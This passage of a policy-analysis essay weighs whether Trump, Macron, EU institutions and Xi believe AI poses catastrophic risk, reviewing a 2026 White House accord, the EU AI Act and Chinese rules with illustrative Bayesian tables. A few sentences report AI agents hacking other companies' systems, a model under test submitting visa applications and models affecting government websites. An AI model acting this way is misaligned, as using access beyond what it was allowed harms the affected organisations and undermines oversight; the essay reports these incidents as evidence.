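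On 29 September, fifteen days after that post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not mean that the companies discussed systems far more capable than people. The one-page text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

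On 4 October Trump named the leaders of his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, who include the director of national intelligence and the head of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The members also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

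On 3 December the White House announced the first dates for the accord's promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

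| Date | Act | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Nobody: it ended a duty on developers |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Federal agencies |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Federal agencies |
| June 2026 | Order on early access to models | Federal agencies, while companies may decline |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Nobody in law |
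| 29 September 2026 | Order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" | Federal agencies |
| 15 October 2026 | Task force adopts its charter | The task force |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines for auditors and controls | Nobody in law |

Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Legal force matters most to a rival, and by that measure the policy has changed less than it seems. Developers have promised more than Biden's order required, including audits and board reviews, but they can withdraw without breaking any law. The president's public position has changed more. In mid-September he denied that AI needed any controls except himself, and by the end of the month he was sponsoring voluntary ones.

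The administration has been much tougher with Anthropic. Boak mentions a temporary ban on one of the company's more advanced models and the Pentagon's attempt to label its models a security risk. Trump boasted of stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. If Trump restricted a model because he feared it, that would be better evidence of concern than the accord. But his administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic, and a president unconcerned about AI might still restrict the products of a company he disliked.

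### What Trump and his advisers said

When Trump signed the accord in September 2026, he did not say that he feared a catastrophe. He compared the text to a constitution, praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the agreement "a form of protection". On the same day he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Two weeks earlier he had dismissed the risks altogether, calling them a hoax, according to the headline of ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By the end of the month he was willing to talk about safety, but as something the companies had taken care of.

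Fifteen days is a short time for Trump to change a conviction, though a private briefing could have led him to. Amodei and other executives had lunch with him before he presented the accord. They may have told him something that alarmed him, or they may equally have told him that he could answer his critics with a voluntary promise. No published account settles this.

The president's advisers disagree. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as the end of the matter and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Two months later he was still attacking proposals for binding rules. The leaders of the task force have been sterner. In October they warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They also told the science advisers to examine "model control and accountability" alongside cybersecurity and biological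 risks, so at least one person on the task force evidently thinks losing control of a model is worth studying.

However, Sacks co-chairs the council of science advisers that will write the report. A foreign analyst should expect it to favor voluntary measures, and should pay close attention if it doesn't. Commissioning a report is also a common way to delay a decision, and the president gives up nothing by ordering this one.

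Trump's silence about catastrophe is weaker evidence of what he believes because his party does not want to hear about it. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to lawmakers and White House advisers, AI leaders have become a political liability, largely because they keep warning of disaster. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". A president who shared Amodei's fears would have a good reason to keep quiet about them. He could still act on them, for example by asking Congress for a law, but Trump has not done that either.

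### New capabilities and rogue agents

Trump had a reason to act whether or not he feared a catastrophe. By late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Basu calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far.

The promise to keep AI tools from accessing systems "in unintended ways" addresses what had gone wrong that summer. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's first action, in October, addressed the same problem by telling companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it at once. Both measures fit the incidents closely, so the incidents probably shaped them.

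OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, but Trump was still calling the proposed limits a conspiracy in mid-September, so that attack alone cannot have convinced him. Either later incidents did, or he responded to the growing number of people alarmed by them.

Part of the administration's anger in October came from embarrassment. Amodei had attended the White House gathering without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites, and the company told officials about them on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official complained to Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. Officials who resent hearing bad news late may demand prompt reports even if they don't believe AI could escape human control.

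The June order is more interesting as evidence of belief, because Trump signed it before the Hugging Face attack and three months before the accord. It suggests that people in his administration already took the hacking abilities of new models seriously, though that is a narrower concern than catastrophe. But a president who wanted only to win a race might have signed it too, so that his own agencies would see the best hacking tools before anyone else had them.

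Evidence about AI capabilities has kept growing since the accord. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Three days later the administration set deadlines for promises it had already obtained, but added no new promises. If new evidence of danger were driving the president's policy, the policy should become stricter as evidence accumulates. Three days is too short for a fair test, but the next few months will provide a better one.

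### What voters wanted

Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November. In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent AI from seriously harming society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Curi cites another poll from that autumn, which found that most Americans saw AI as bad for society.

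"Serious harm to society" can mean lost jobs or damage to children as easily as a catastrophe, so the 73% do not necessarily fear losing control of AI. Opinion on slowing development in general may well differ from opinion on slowing it while China carries on.

These polls do not show that voters had turned against AI in the months before the accord, because about 60% of Americans already supported a six-month pause in the 2023 polling that Roussel and colleagues cite. The questions differ, so the fall from 60% to 55% is not evidence of a trend. But a majority favoured slowing down throughout Trump's second term, including while he was removing rules. If public opinion made him change course, it was probably because voters had begun to care more about a view they already held, or because an election was near.

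Data centres probably did much to make the subject urgent. Communities across the country opposed them because of electricity costs and other local effects, and Reuters described the backlash as a political challenge for Republicans. Yet on the day of the accord, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. When asked whether this would hurt his party, he said that technology companies would make communities "happy". A president who simply followed the polls would have made concessions on data centres first, because voters' complaints about them were the most specific. Trump instead gave voters a safety agreement that placed little burden on the industry and did not restrict construction.

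The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major factor. But according to Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The two findings are compatible. A loyal Democrat who is angry about data centres can truthfully call them a major factor in her vote even if she would have voted the same way without them. An issue also decides few races if both candidates take the popular side, and the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The exit poll also grouped AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been thinking only of their electricity bills.

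Trump's expectations in September matter more for judging his motives than how people voted in November. He could see worrying polls and an angry public, and he had good reason to think Republicans might lose seats over AI. He cannot run for president again, but losing Congress would expose him to hearings and hostile legislation. He was therefore under strong pressure, even if AI turned out to change few results.

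The administration stuck with the accord after the vote, which is weak evidence that it was more than an election manoeuvre. A month later, the administration had obtained dates and was publicising them. But by then a Democratic Congress was due to take over in January, and a record of voluntary action could help Trump argue that no law was needed.

### Money raised and money spent

Reports of the campaign money differ by a factor of ten, largely because they count different things. Most of the money passed through super PACs, political funds that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In July 2026 Stan put the sector's spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars, citing CNBC. Records from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show that far less reached races.

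Leading the Future, the pro-industry fund that attacked Alex Bores, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By mid-October 2026, it and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and held a little over $20 million, which leaves about half of the original sum unexplained. Part of the gap is a $25 million donation that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew after his staff protested. The rest may be other unpaid pledges and running costs that do not count as campaign spending.

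In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed FEC records for Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, which favours tighter regulation. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the race involving Bores. The $27 million given earlier for that race is higher because it includes other funds that supported him.

| Amount | What it counts |
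|---|---|
| "Hundreds of millions" | The whole sector's spending, as news reports put it in July 2026 |
| Over $100m | Leading the Future's money at its launch |
| $50.7m | Spending on primaries by the Leading the Future and Public First networks |
| $28.4m | All spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates up to mid-October |
| $21.3m | The two networks' spending for and against Bores |
| $8.2m | Leading the Future's share of that |

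If the two sources count spending the same way, Public First's network must have spent at least $22 million on the primaries, because Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million in total. The two sides were therefore much closer in spending than in their original fundraising. Some money was never available for campaigns, because Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections.

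By the end of October, only 5% of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the funds had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. After the vote, Transformer, which is sympathetic to regulation, judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well. The spending records support its judgment about the industry's groups.

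These funds tried to influence Congress and state legislatures, so their record is only indirect evidence about pressure on the president. Donations to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, are more relevant. AI executives and investors were among its largest individual donors in 2025. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, separately from the donation he later withdrew from Leading the Future.

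The donations may have gained the executives a hearing, but they do not explain why Trump stopped at voluntary promises. Brockman, who attended the White House meeting, joined Altman on 30 November in calling for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, so by then at least one of the largest donors was asking for more restraint than the president had offered.

### The companies that asked for rules

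Well before September, Anthropic had complained that policy was moving too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In September, rivals began to agree with him. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction.

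They wanted to go further than the accord they had signed. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November he published a second essay proposing mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators placed inside the laboratories. He also wanted a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help develop the next one, and he wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases. Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

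Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the plan's fixed costs, while a business that makes many small custom models would have to pay them repeatedly or give up. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic is suspected of being both a "Baptist", who supports regulation on moral grounds, and a "bootlegger", who profits from it.

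No company seems to have answered Sacks directly. In his essay, Amodei defends binding rules by arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". This explains why a sincere company might want a law, but it does not address the cost to small firms. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt them. Safety campaigners would object, because they have long argued that smaller models are dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Sacks has therefore identified a real difficulty in designing the law, but binding rules do not have to favour the largest companies.

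Anthropic's conduct supports both interpretations of its motives. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed preliminary training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A firm that cared only about its market position would be reluctant to do this. But in October Anthropic also drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it says it opposes overriding them unless strict federal rules replace them. One of its officials then retreated from parts of the bill. Stan describes a single national framework as the industry's consistent demand.

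Whether or not the companies were sincere, their requests removed one of a leader's usual excuses for inaction. A concerned leader may fail to regulate because industry would fight the rule, but by the autumn of 2026 several leading developers were asking for one. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report from the day after Trump's "conspiracy" post, describes the president as leading the opposition to them.

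The six companies that signed the accord were not unanimous about a slowdown. Meta and Nvidia do not appear among those that called for one in September. A voluntary text may have been the most that all six would accept, but the president could have asked Congress for more. His party held both houses, and Democrats were pressing for stronger action. However, the Associated Press noted that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology, and Rick Scott, a Republican senator, doubted that it could agree on anything about AI.

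### What a foreign analyst could conclude in December 2026

The incidents best explain what the accord covers, and the election is the most likely reason for its timing. The companies' requests made it easy for Trump to get signatures, but he gave the leading laboratories much less than they wanted. His own beliefs may also have changed, though everything on the public record can be explained without assuming that they did.

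Trump's administration probably worries about AI systems that hack, and Trump probably no longer finds it useful to deny all danger in public. There is little evidence that he believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and his remarks in September suggest that he doesn't.

The accord itself should only slightly change an estimate of whether Trump is concerned. As an illustration, suppose a concerned president in his position would have sought binding rules with probability 0.45, settled for a voluntary accord with probability 0.50, and done nothing with probability 0.05. Suppose the probabilities for an unconcerned president are 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. The accord then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, so an analyst who began with a 30% estimate that Trump was concerned should lower it to about 22%.

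This result depends on how a concerned president would weigh the race with China. If he thought binding rules would let China overtake the United States, he might choose a voluntary accord with probability 0.75. The ratio would then be 1 and the estimate would stay at 30%. The accord is not evidence of concern under either assumption, though a government that read only its title might think it was.

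The new Congress may soon provide better evidence. According to Transformer's post-election analysis, strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, though it would need Trump's signature. The table starts from an estimate of 25% and again uses invented probabilities.

| What Trump does | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of concern, from 25% |
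|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks Congress for binding rules before it acts | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 71% |
| Signs a binding bill that passed narrowly | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 47% |
| Vetoes that bill | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 9% |
| Signs a binding bill that also overrides state laws | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 32% |
| Signs a binding bill that two-thirds of both houses support | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 30% |

The last two signatures would reveal little about what Trump believes. He has wanted to override state AI laws since 2025, so he might accept federal duties on developers in exchange. And two-thirds of both houses can pass a law over his veto, so refusing to sign would embarrass him without stopping the bill. A narrow bill without such a bargain would be a much better test, especially now that the midterms are over and Trump cannot run again.

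A veto would also have to be interpreted carefully, since Trump could reject a Democratic bill because Democrats wrote it or because he agrees with Sacks about small firms. If he vetoed it and proposed a strict alternative, the estimate should fall much less than the table indicates.

Smaller acts will come sooner. If a company has not hired an auditor by 31 December, the administration can ignore this, complain in public, or ask for legal powers to force the company to hire one. A president who privately feared losing control of AI would probably find out who the auditors were and what they had been allowed to see. An analyst could also watch whether the task force publishes the risk report's findings on model control, and whether Trump asks for money to act on them when the subject is out of the news.

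## Rules made in Brussels and Beijing

Newsom, Hochul and Trump each had a decision to make, so an analyst could ask what a concerned person in their place would have done. No single person makes that decision for a European Union law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the law, and the elected European Parliament must then agree on a text with the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states. China has one leader who could decide how the country acts in a race, but outsiders seldom learn which rules he asked for and which he merely allowed.

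### How duties on models entered the EU AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI according to its use. The proposal would impose strict duties for a program that ranked job applicants but not for one that recommended films. It had no rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which have thousands of uses.

The governments filled this gap before Parliament did. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the Council's common position of 6 December 2022, which added a section treating general-purpose AI much like high-risk systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so public excitement about it cannot explain the section. In June 2023, Parliament added separate duties for "foundation models", the large models that developers adapt into many products.

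That autumn, France, Germany and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models while the two sides were negotiating a joint text. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting on 9 November two hours early because they had nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he left the room giving the deal a 10% chance at best.

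On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, summarised in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. AI experts warned the German government that people would regard an Act without foundation models as a historic failure. Nine days after the paper, the talks were still stuck, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December, after three days of negotiation. It added separate rules for general-purpose models to the older rules on uses, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024).

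| | What the three governments proposed | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on model developers | None in the law, only a code of conduct | Documentation and a copyright policy for nearly all; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for the most capable models |
| Details | Data sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies | A voluntary code of practice |
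| Penalties | None at first, later only for repeated breaches | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Supervision | A European body that writes guidelines | An AI Office that can evaluate models and restrict access to them |

Parliament kept the duties in the law, but the governments got most of the detail left out. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said in November that delegating the matter was "not the desired scenario". Yet CSIS finds the four duties on the most capable models so broad that developers need the code of practice to know what to do.

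Companies then took the dispute to the code, complaining that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group drafting the code's technical safety measures, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires developers to use outside evaluators unless their model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

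### What Macron's objection revealed

Three similar statements appeared within three days in November 2023. On the 16th Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, argued that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). On the 17th President Emmanuel Macron told a start-up event that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" (Manila Bulletin, *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation*, 2023). The joint paper of the 18th located the risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

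Macron and the three governments did not necessarily copy Mistral. France had objected on 9 November, a week before Mensch's statement, and the Commission had built its 2021 proposal on the same idea. The company and the president agreed, but the dates don't show who persuaded whom.

Personal connections are better evidence of company influence. Fortune (2023) reported that Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, who had been Macron's digital minister, handled its lobbying. It also described the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, a local developer whose investors included SAP and Bosch. France and Germany openly told negotiators that companies such as Mistral would suffer. Italy's position is harder to explain this way because it had no similarly prominent developer to protect.

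Accounts also differ on whether the governments changed their minds. Agence Europe and Tech Policy Press both call the objection a U-turn, which would suggest new pressure. CSIS says that member states had been reluctant to impose duties on frontier developers from the outset. Both may be right, because the Council's 2022 text covered general-purpose AI but left much of the substance for later. Governments could have accepted a vague promise of duties and still objected when Parliament made the duties specific.

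Macron kept objecting after the deal. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023) reports his complaint that Europe was about to regulate "things that we no longer produce or invent", while Britain would face no such restrictions. He suggested reopening the rules if Europe lost its pioneers. French media took this partly as an attack on Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had championed the Act, so personal rivalry may have made his criticism harsher. Still, his own words about a specific text are more direct evidence of his views than the Act itself.

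Suppose, for illustration, that a concerned president with a promising company to protect would have opposed the model rules with probability 0.35, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.65. The opposition then has a likelihood ratio of 0.54 and lowers an initial estimate of 30% that the president is concerned to about 19%. In February 2024 all 27 governments approved the final text. Blocking a finished deal would have isolated France, so either kind of president would very likely have approved it. If the probabilities were 0.97 for a concerned president and 0.92 for an unconcerned one, the approval raises the initial 30% only to 31%.

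The objection is evidence of what Macron believed in 2023, when he wanted regulators to leave the models alone and look only at their uses. His position has since changed. On 9 November 2026 he brought together about 50 government leaders, developers and researchers, in Paris and online. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he wrote that AI's rapid advance "poses real risks to our collective security". The meeting's declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

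Macron cannot run in the French presidential election of 2027, so he has less need to please voters. But the declaration is a non-binding signal, and most of the models it concerns are foreign. France had also just accused Iran of sabotaging refrigeration at about 700 shops, so he may have been thinking mainly of cyberattacks. On 3 December he urged Europe to invest faster in AI to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). An estimate of his concern should be higher than in 2023, though probably not by much.

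### Whose belief is in the compromise?

No one in the negotiations started from the position the Act ended up with, so the text doesn't represent any one party's opinion. Parliament's insistence on duties for AI models reveals something about Parliament, but its members had several reasons for it. Benifei told a conference in November 2023 that they wanted to put "our chip on the table" on regulation and fundamental rights, at a time when Washington, London and the G7 were making their own moves. Members could want that influence and the protection of rights without fearing catastrophe.

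The content is just as mixed. CSIS notes that the European code covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as weapons and loss of control, which makes it broader than any American state law. A member could therefore vote for the same chapter out of concern about discrimination or fear of runaway AI. The European rules also reach more models. Their strictest duties start at 10^25 computing operations, which about eighteen models had passed by May 2026. Only three had passed California's threshold of 10^26.

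The European code is also not independent of the American laws. Bengio had campaigned for SB 1047 before he worked on the code, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that Newsom commissioned, was vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency. CSIS found many of the same companies and civil society groups active in both places. This looks like one advocacy coalition working on two continents, so a foreign analyst should count it only once.

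The Commission's later conduct reveals more about it. In November 2025 it proposed postponing parts of the Act after companies and member states complained that the necessary technical standards were missing, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendments were in force by late July 2026. They delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit checks, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change, according to National Law Review, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement.

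Brussels may have kept its frontier rules while loosening everything else for reasons other than fear of frontier AI. The duties on models had applied since August 2025 and did not depend on the missing standards. They also fall mostly on American companies, so keeping them put little burden on European industry.

The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National governments have shown even less urgency about their share of the work. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline,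 only eight had told the Commission who their contact point for market supervision would be (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

On 24 August the AI Office's small staff sent its first formal requests for information to model developers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes them as more demanding than their title suggested. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Few voters had heard of that problem, so the question is decent evidence that somebody in the Commission worries about control of AI.

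National leaders would make most of the important choices about how Europe acts in an AI race. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, want a global agreement on AI, but neither commands an army, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems. An analyst should therefore look past the Act to what each national leader has said and done about it, as with Macron.

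### Who makes Chinese AI rules

Most of China's binding rules on AI come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, which gives its rules some of his authority. But the CAC's main job is to police what people see and write online. Other bodies handle growth and technology: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, and the ministries for industry and science promote new technology.

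China loosened its 2023 rules on generative AI between the draft and the final version. The CAC's April draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version, which the CAC issued in July with six other bodies, including the NDRC, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The rules also no longer covered models that companies did not offer to the public. That exemption matters for catastrophic risk because a company could lose control of a model that it uses only internally.

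Somebody persuaded the Cyberspace Administration of China to soften its draft rules. It may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, which was concerned about growth, companies that sent in comments, or a leader who feared falling behind the United States. The draft and final rules are public, but there is no reliable account of what happened between them, whereas in California an analyst could compare State Senator Scott Wiener's drafts with lists of registered opponents.

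Scholars often supply ideas before officials take them up. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in 2023. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) presents interviews with two legal scholars, one from the same academy, about how to legislate faster. These scholars resemble Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, except that they cannot introduce a bill themselves and have to wait until the leadership wants one.

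China's government announced in 2023 that it would submit a draft AI law, but in November 2026 the country still had no unified national law on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The title translates as "China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation." The news came from a press conference held by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, so the eventual law may promote AI as much as restrain it.

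### Content rules and catastrophic risk

China regulates in great detail what AI systems say. Before a company opens a chatbot to the public, it must filter the training data and test the model against a list of 31 risks, which range from subversive statements to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. In July 2026 the CAC released a draft cyberbullying law that covers abuse with AI, as AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reports. China's measures that mention catastrophic risk are more recent and much less binding.

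| Measure | Main subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) and the tests that go with them | Illegal or harmful content | Binding on public services |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (in force since January 2026) | Support for AI, ethics, monitoring of risks | Binding, but without detailed duties on developers |
| Supreme People's Court opinion (2026) | Who pays when AI causes harm | Guides the courts |
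| National emergency plan (2025) | AI incidents, in a list with earthquakes and epidemics | Directs government bodies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Includes help with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves | Guidance |
| Safety standards for development and deployment | Includes loss of human control | Planned |

The court's opinion concerns ordinary harm. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a provider of AI software is liable only if at fault, and that, according to the official commentary, developers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. The standard for robots is stricter. The opinion gives developers a reason to be careful, but a leader could approve of it without ever having thought about catastrophe.

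The emergency plan and the framework are more relevant. Officials who list AI with earthquakes evidently think it could kill many people, and the experts who wrote about self-copying models share a worry with safety staff at American laboratories. Yet at the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese developers had published a policy for managing catastrophic risks, although the state could have required one as easily as it requires political filtering.

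The gap between China's content rules and its safety rules is evidence of the leadership's priorities up to now, but it doesn't prove that leaders care about censorship and not about catastrophe. They may have thought that Chinese companies' models were not yet capable enough to be dangerous. Companies may also test more than they publish, as one anonymous source has claimed about DeepSeek. The planned standards could narrow the gap.

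### What Xi has said

In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's most senior officials, that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. He could not have been reacting to ChatGPT, which came out four years later. But the phrase is ambiguous, because Chinese officials had long used similar words for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and "controllable" may also mean controllable by the Party.

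He was more specific when he spoke to the Politburo again in April 2025, calling for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". These are preparations for accidents. His audience was Chinese officials, although state media published a summary that foreigners could read.

Xi's best-known statement came in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions. He said that AI must always remain under human control, according to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua in China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

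"Human control" is less ambiguous than "controllable". But Xi was addressing foreign governments, and in the same passage he urged them to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export restrictions. A leader who was unconcerned about AI's risks but wanted more chips and influence could have given the same speech. Xi also encouraged open-source AI. A leader who feared that models might escape control would have some reason to hesitate about that, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. Perhaps Xi considers today's models safe enough, or perhaps he cares more about spreading Chinese technology.

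After Xi speaks, ministries, standards bodies and professors repeat his words. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a professor's article on AI law from *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper for intellectuals. The Party journal *Qiushi* reprinted the article. It is a good guide to what Party editors consider acceptable, but neither it nor the dozens of official documents that quote Xi are further evidence of what he believes.

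### Does a closed system give a cleaner view?

A Chinese rule arguably does reveal what Xi believes, because he faces no election, opposition party or campaign fund with $100 million to spend. If pressure made Newsom's signature and Trump's accord so hard to interpret, a rule from a leader without such pressure should be close to the case in the first row of the earlier table, where a signature raised the estimate of concern from 30% to 72%.

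Public opinion can put pressure on China's leaders even without elections. The Party watches for unrest, and a rule on cyberbullying or job losses may be an attempt to prevent it. Companies also help write technical standards. Provincial and city officials, whose careers depend partly on economic growth, compete to attract AI businesses and have little reason to enforce a rule that would drive one away. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that officials and companies in both China and the United States use talk of an AI race to resist regulation.

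Even a rule that hurts powerful companies may have a commercial purpose. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large technology companies towards fields such as AI and driverless cars. A foreign analyst who saw only the damage to the companies might have mistaken the crackdown for caution about technology.

The greatest difficulty is that the leader may have had little to do with a particular rule. Suppose a rule Xi decides on himself appears with probability 0.60 if he is concerned and 0.10 if he is not, as in the case without pressure. Suppose also that a rule the ministries settle among themselves appears with probability 0.50 whether or not he is concerned.

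| Chance that Xi decided on the rule himself | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of concern, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 6 | 72% |
| One in two | 1.83 | 44% |
| One in five | 1.24 | 35% |

The last figure is almost the same as the 34% for a leader who signs under strong pressure. Observers of rival states often assume that everything happens on the leader's orders, and an analyst who assumes this about Xi will read far too much into a technical standard.

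Bureaucratic politics also obscures leaders' beliefs more in some Chinese rules than in others. Rivalry between the CAC and the NDRC can explain the wording of the 2023 rules, but it does not explain well why Xi chose to spend a Politburo session on AI. The closer a decision is to the top of the Party, the more it should count as evidence of what leaders believe, provided that it is an actual decision rather than a slogan.

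### What outsiders can see

Analysts cannot measure the pressure on a leader in a closed political system, but that pressure is not necessarily greater than in an open one.

| Evidence | Brussels | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
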